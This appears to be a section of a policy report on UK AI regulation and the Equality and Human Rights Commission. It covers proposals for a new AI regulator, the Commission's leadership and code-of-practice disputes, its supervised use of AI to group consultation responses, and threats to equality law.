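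The proposed regulator would be independent and have its own statute. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it would monitor AI harms, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish wrongdoing. It would also be the central point of contact for anyone worried about a use of AI, which addresses Stephenson's point about the Uber Eats courier who had little idea where to turn. The committee is less direct about resources. Neither its summary nor its announcement calls for more money for existing regulators, although the freeze in the Commission's budget was a large part of what Stephenson told it.

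### The case for building on what exists

At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti said the Joint Committee on Human Rights had received a great deal of evidence in favour of an AI-specific regulator or oversight body. The three regulators giving evidence were unenthusiastic. Stephenson said the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including for work with each other. She accepted that less regulated areas, such as social security, might need something extra. Breeze thought the answer depended on whether AI is more like electricity, which governments leave to the regulators of each sector, or more like medicines. He wanted any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom.

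Existing regulators have an interest in arguing against a new one, which could take over some of their responsibilities and compete for their funding, but their practical objections are good. A new regulator would need the same scarce machine learning specialists that Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office already compete with private companies to hire. It would also take years to set up, whereas the Commission could hire a few people within months of getting the money. However, better funding would not give any existing regulator the power to approve products before release, nor would it extend equality law to developers who fall outside it.

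Narayan defended the government's approach by telling the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI is much more like the internet than a medicine, so regulators should mostly check compliance after release, as they do with other technologies. The government looks for gaps in the law one harm at a time. His example was online safety, where ministers found that the law did not cover some chatbots and sought powers to include them. When Onwurah asked for an example from another field, Narayan described in general terms how departments review their rules and listen to the public.

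A harm-by-harm approach depends on someone noticing the harm. Lord Murray, a Conservative member of the committee, raised the case of an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions had used to look for benefit fraud and that had produced discriminatory outcomes. He said the government learned of the problem in 2024 because campaign groups had challenged it. Narayan replied that the public sector equality duty applied and that departments had to enforce their standards properly. But the duty had applied all along, and the Commission is responsible for enforcing it. If outside groups have to uncover the problem, the government's approach relies on them to do part of a regulator's work.

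Lord Murray also asked whether people could get adequate redress. Narayan listed claims for breach of contract or negligence, complaints to the Information Commissioner, reports to online platforms and employment cases. He did not mention the Commission or claim that these routes could cope with harm on a large scale. He said he worried about automation helping offenders faster than it helped those trying to stop them, and that building up regulators' capability was a priority.

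### What a new regulator would leave to the Commission

A new AI regulator would probably take over the work the Commission is least equipped to do, such as testing models for bias before release and checking developers' due diligence. Under the Equality Act, the Commission could still fund claimants, intervene in court cases and enforce the public sector equality duty, whether or not a decision involved AI.

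It would also have to deal with accurate systems that people use unfairly. Stephenson made this point to the Joint Committee on Human Rights about live facial recognition in London, which police had used much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. Better software would not change that, because officers choose where to put the cameras. An AI regulator might approve the product without settling whether the police were using it lawfully.

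Many complaints would concern both bodies. In the Uber Eats case, the AI regulator would presumably have asked why the software failed more often on Black faces, and the Commission would have asked why the company let a failed check stop someone working. Parliament would have to decide which body would lead and how they would share evidence. The simplest solution would be to require the new regulator by law to consult the Commission on discrimination, which would give the Commission a firmer position than it has with the DRCF. Ministers who had just paid for an AI regulator might also see less reason to fund AI expertise at the Commission, even though much of the discrimination work would stay there.

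The position on human rights is less clear. The committee wants the Bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified. Stephenson understood the convention to bring together existing standards and give regulators no new powers. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP on the committee, read it as extending governments' obligations to the whole private sector. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this was "still an open question". If Swayne is right, ratification could lead to human rights duties for private companies, which the Human Rights Act does not cover. Parliament would then have to decide whether the Commission or the new regulator should enforce them.

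### Waiting for the government

A new prime minister took office while the Joint Committee on Human Rights was finishing its report, and on 20 July 2026 Narayan became a minister of state in both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department, with the right to attend Cabinet. The committee welcomed the greater prominence this gave to AI. The AI minister now also works partly in the department that funds the Commission. That doesn't put him in charge of its budget, but it should make it easier to have the conversation about capacity that Stephenson says never happened.

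In a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was examining how "our existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond". He was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter leaves room for a new regulator and is more open than his evidence in February. But he said the government's overriding priority was safety and security, and did not mention equality or human rights.

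The government had two months, until 14 November, to respond to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Three days after the deadline it had published nothing, and ten campaigners and experts wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to protest. They included the heads of Big Brother Watch and of Glitch, a charity that works on online abuse, and the director of strategy at Privacy International, all of whom had given evidence to the committee. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, republished their *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December alongside a petition. In the letter, they said they feared that the government "systematically overlooks the human rights implications" of AI. They asked for a Bill with duties on everyone involved in building and using AI, and for an independent oversight body with enough capacity, power and resources to hold them to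 account. They did not mention the Commission.

The day after the letter, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It lists ten gaps in the UK's approach, including the lack of a power to stop dangerous systems and weaknesses in liability and redress. The report focuses mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and several of the gaps relate to access to those models and evidence of their safety before release. A law written mainly to fill those gaps could do very little about an ordinary hiring tool that rejects too many Black applicants, even if it did a lot about models that escape human control.

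## Leadership changes, public controversies and the Commission's standing

The Minister for Women and Equalities appoints the Commission's chair and other commissioners, who make up its board. Two parliamentary committees question the government's choice of chair before the appointment but cannot block it. The minister's equality office is part of the Cabinet Office, which funds the Commission. The government therefore chooses the leaders and sets the budget of a body that may have to take it to court.

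The Commission's standing affects its AI work. It has too few staff to compel evidence often, so it relies on organisations to cooperate. It also needs people to come forward, and those who suspect that an algorithm has treated them unfairly may not approach a regulator they believe is against them. Ministers may also find it easier to cut the Commission's budget if it has few supporters.

### From Falkner to Stephenson

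Baroness Falkner chaired the Commission from December 2020 until late 2025. During her term, the Commission changed its position on sex and gender. Sex Matters (2025), a charity that campaigns for clarity about sex in law, calls the change "a course correction". Others saw it as a betrayal, and the LGBT Foundation cut ties in 2022, saying the Commission was "no longer fit for purpose".

A coalition led by the LGBT charity Stonewall complained three times to the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, which checks such bodies against UN standards of independence. The alliance investigated and found that the Commission still fully complied with those standards, according to Sex Matters, which took the Commission's side. Losing its accreditation would have damaged the Commission internationally but would not have affected its powers under the Equality Acts.

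In 2023 the Commission opened an inquiry into staff complaints about Falkner's conduct. She denied wrongdoing. The Commission paused the inquiry after details leaked to the press. It closed the inquiry that October without taking action against her, so the episode provides little evidence of how well she ran the organisation.

The government chose Mary-Ann Stephenson to succeed her. Stephenson had run two groups that campaign for women's equality, the Women's Budget Group and the Fawcett Society. The Joint Committee on Human Rights and the Women and Equalities Committee questioned her on 1 July 2025 and wrote to the minister the next day. Their *Appointment of the Chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2025) praised her record on women's rights but declined to endorse her. They doubted that she had the leadership experience for the job, or enough knowledge of other groups' problems,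 including those related to race and disability. They also said that the Commission had "lost the trust of some communities", which was not her fault, and that she had not persuaded the committees she could win it back.

AI came up at the hearing but was not among the committees' reasons. They did ask the minister, Bridget Phillipson, to consider whether the Commission had the capacity to deal with emerging technologies. She replied on 17 July that she would weigh their points alongside evidence from the wider recruitment process. She then appointed Stephenson anyway, as Local Government Lawyer's *New chair of equalities watchdog confirmed* reported.

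Stephenson's supporters thought the committees had treated her unfairly. The women's rights charity FiLiA argued in its *Letter in support of Dr Mary-Ann Stephenson* that a chair leads the board and does not run the organisation. This argument is weak, because the official role description asked for someone able to "lead and manage a major high-profile organisation". FiLiA's stronger complaint was that the committees spent very little of the hearing on race and disability, then found her lacking on those subjects. Sex Matters accused committee members of hostility to gender-critical beliefs, which equality law protects and which hold, roughly, that sex is real, immutable and important. It objected to an MP asking Stephenson to explain a £25 donation towards a woman's discrimination case.

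The committees also called the number of vacancies on the board "untenable". The Equality Act 2006 requires between 10 and 15 commissioners. The minister appointed Ali Harris, who runs the human rights charity Equally Ours, and Shazia Choudhry, a law professor at Oxford, as interim commissioners for 12 months from January 2026 (EHRC, *News at the Equality and Human Rights Commission*, 2026). By May the government was writing to Parliament about further appointments (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Correspondence from the Minister of State for Women and Equalities*, 2026). The two committees had asked for commissioners who understood discrimination against particular groups and could challenge the chair, but had not asked for anyone who understood technology.

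### The code of practice

In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *For Women Scotland* that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. The Commission published an interim update within ten days and then revised its draft code of practice, a guide of over 300 pages for service providers, public bodies and associations. Courts can refer to the code, but it does not make law. The code says single-sex services must admit people by biological sex, and providers should make sure trans people still have a service they can use. It also says checking everyone who enters a toilet would be disproportionate.

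Critics say the code will push trans people out of public life. At the hearing for the Women and Equalities Committee's *Work of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) 2026-27* (2026), the Labour MP Nadia Whittome cited a government assessment that the code could put trans people at greater risk of violence. Kevin McKenna, a Labour MP and former nurse, said hospitals had neither the staff nor the side rooms to provide a third option alongside male and female wards. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, warned that updating this code without the parallel one on employment would confuse employers.

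Defenders of the code say it only explains the law. Stephenson told the Women and Equalities Committee that women need single-sex services when they are undressed, asleep or recovering from male violence, and that failing to provide them can itself be discrimination. Rodgers's *EHRC Chair Mary-Ann Stephenson* (2026) reports that almost 150 MPs signed a motion against the code. Stephenson replied that blocking the code would leave the law unchanged and service providers without guidance. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, had already lost a High Court challenge to the interim update, according to the EHRC's *Comment on judicial review brought by Good Law Project* (February 2026).

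The code was due to take effect on 5 August 2026, after Parliament's 40-day scrutiny period passed without objection, according to Beyond The Vote (2026). The argument continued in November, when Holyrood's *EHRC chair* (2026) reported Stephenson's view that people were stoking fear about the code, and LGBT groups' evidence that trans Scots were in "misery".

### How the Commission used AI on the responses

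The Commission had consulted on an earlier draft in autumn 2024 and received about 500 responses. When it consulted again after the ruling, it received more than 50,000. It first allowed two weeks for replies, then extended this to six, half the time it had given the year before.

On 31 July 2025 the Good Law Project said leaked documents showed that the Commission planned not to read half of the consultation responses and would let AI decide whose stories to hear. According to a leaked message, the method might miss insightful points made by only one or a few people, but acting on 50,000 separate points was impractical. The message includes no proportion, and another version of the post, *The EHRC is ignoring trans voices*, says "some" instead of "half". The next day, Good Law Project's *EHRC consultation* (2025) added that staff were "overwhelmed by volume" and would sort the responses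 under five themes, and that the board wanted a new draft by 18 August.

Wareham's *EHRC confirms AI used for consultation about segregating Trans+ people* reports that the Commission confirmed to the news site QueerAF that it was making "supervised use of AI" alongside legal assessment. Local Government Lawyer reported that the Commission, in a letter to The Times, called this approach responsible and widely used. When the Green MP Siân Berry asked the government about it, a minister replied that how to analyse a consultation was for the Commission to decide, according to Parallel Parliament's *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2025).

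Critics were not reassured. TransActual's *Statement on delivery of EHRC consultation responses to the equalities ministers* (2025) describes how the trans rights group collected copies of 375 responses and delivered them to ministers itself. Stonewall's *The Equality and Human Rights Commission announces draft Code of Practice* (2025) says that the use of AI led many people to question whether the consultation was meaningful.

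Lord Alton raised the episode with Stephenson at the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. She defended the decision, although she had not been chair when it was made. She said that the software had grouped the responses but had not summarised them or written any reply, and that other public bodies did the same. She thought the complaints were really about the code.

Her claim that the job would otherwise have taken several years or several hundred thousand pounds is plausible. At ten minutes each, 50,000 responses would take about 8,300 hours to read, which is five years of one person's work and roughly £350,000 at the Commission's average staff cost. Ten people could have done it in six months, but the 18 August deadline was only seven weeks after the consultation closed. The Commission sent the draft to ministers in early September, and they did not publish a code until the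 following May. People would have had time to read every response, though the Commission could not have known that.

Stephenson is probably right that many critics would have objected to the code however the Commission had read the responses, but this does not answer the point in the leaked message. In a consultation, a problem that only one small charity has noticed may matter more than one that 10,000 people mention. Sorting responses by theme is good at finding common points but may hide rare ones unless somebody looks for them. Stephenson said people reviewed the themes, but did not say whether anyone read every response.

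She also did not name the software or say how staff had checked its work. The Commission is subject to the same equality duty as councils, and it would expect a council to be able to answer such questions about its own AI. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, sitting beside her, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that his office had recently published its internal policy on using AI. The Commission could improve its credibility with little effort by publishing an account of how it sorted the responses and what it learned.

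### Evidence of an effect on AI work

It is easy to assume that these disputes have weakened the Commission's oversight of AI. The evidence for this is thin.

The code took up a great deal of staff time. Stephenson told the Women and Equalities Committee that the employment code was also out of date and that a growing list of sectors wanted detailed guidance from the Commission. Much of this work needs discrimination lawyers and policy staff, who are also the people likely to work on AI, so AI probably lost some of their time. But neither Stephenson nor the chief executive, John Kirkpatrick, said that anyone had moved between the two.

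The dispute's effect on parliamentary scrutiny is clearer. Committee members asked 75 numbered questions at that hearing in June 2026, most of them about the code and none about AI discrimination. Sarah Owen, who chairs the committee, acknowledged at the end that other parts of the Commission's work needed attention. The time MPs spent on toilets and hospital wards left less time to ask why the Commission has produced so little on AI in recruitment.

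AI has also become less prominent in the Commission's plans. It was a major part of the 2022 strategy but has no heading of its own in the current one. Stephenson told the Women and Equalities Committee that the plan's longer programmes cover access to public transport for disabled and older people, discrimination in the uniformed services, and the balance between different groups' rights. The last overlaps with the dispute over sex and gender, although it also covers protest and religious hatred. A shortage of money is a simpler explanation for AI's lower priority than displacement by that dispute, because the Commission was already short of money for AI when it ruled out separate guidance on the government's AI principles, a year before the Supreme Court ruling.

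The Commission has lost partners, including the LGBT Foundation in 2022, but the loss has no obvious connection to AI. Some trans people may now be unwilling to complain to the Commission about, for example, an identity check that fails to recognise them, though this is a guess. If so, it would be a serious loss. Stephenson has tried to repair relations. She had met Stonewall by January and had held more than 70 meetings with civil society organisations and others by June 2026.

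Other regulators and government departments kept working with the Commission on AI throughout. EHRC said its deputy chief executive attended a meeting of regulators at 10 Downing Street about the government's AI plans while staff were reviewing the 50,000 responses. In January 2026 EHRC reported that it was still advising Parliament on AI and discussing regulators' own use of it. That autumn the ODI, a non-profit that promotes trust in data, held an event called *Data Ethics Professionals #16* about the Commission's message on AI and proxy data, which can stand in for a protected characteristic.

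The change of chair made little visible difference to the Commission's approach to AI. In 2023, Falkner called the safeguards on AI inadequate and said she was "ambitious" for the Commission's role, WiredGov reported. Under her, the Commission funded the Uber Eats courier's case and intervened against the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy. Stephenson has raised similar concerns with MPs and, like Falkner, asked for more money, but she has put more emphasis on working through other regulators.

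Ministers froze the budget long before either chair arrived, so controversy does not explain it either. The Commission has had some friction with the present government. In July 2026 Phillipson defended her department's assessment of the code after Stephenson had criticised its evidence, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Women and Equalities re Govt Equality Impact Assessment* (2026). But the government also wants to give the Commission more to do, including enforcing a new duty on public bodies to consider economic inequality, which suggests it has not given up on the regulator.

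### Proposals to repeal equality law

A change of government could do far more damage to the AI work than these disputes have. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, calls the Equality Act 2010 a valuable "shield" against discrimination but wants to repeal the public sector equality duty "in its entirety", according to The Week's *Equality guidelines* (2026). She says it has become a legal "minefield". Stephenson told Rodgers that the duty takes the burden off individuals, most of whom never complain or go to court.

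That argument is especially strong for AI, because people often cannot tell that an algorithm has treated them unfairly. Without the duty, the Commission could no longer assess how a council had considered bias before buying a system. The council would also lose a strong legal reason to demand answers from the supplier. Discrimination by the system would still be unlawful, but someone would have to discover and prove it.

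Reform UK, which Rodgers described in mid-2026 as the highest-polling party, would go further and repeal the whole Act, replacing part of it with a proposed Women and Motherhood Protection Act. The party says the Act does not protect white men, though Stephenson pointed out that white men have won sex and race discrimination cases under it. Repeal would not abolish the Commission, which was created by a different statute, but most of its enforcement powers depend on breaches of the 2010 Act. Unless Parliament also passed a new law against race discrimination, a courier locked out by software that worked badly on Black faces would have no discrimination claim for the Commission to fund.
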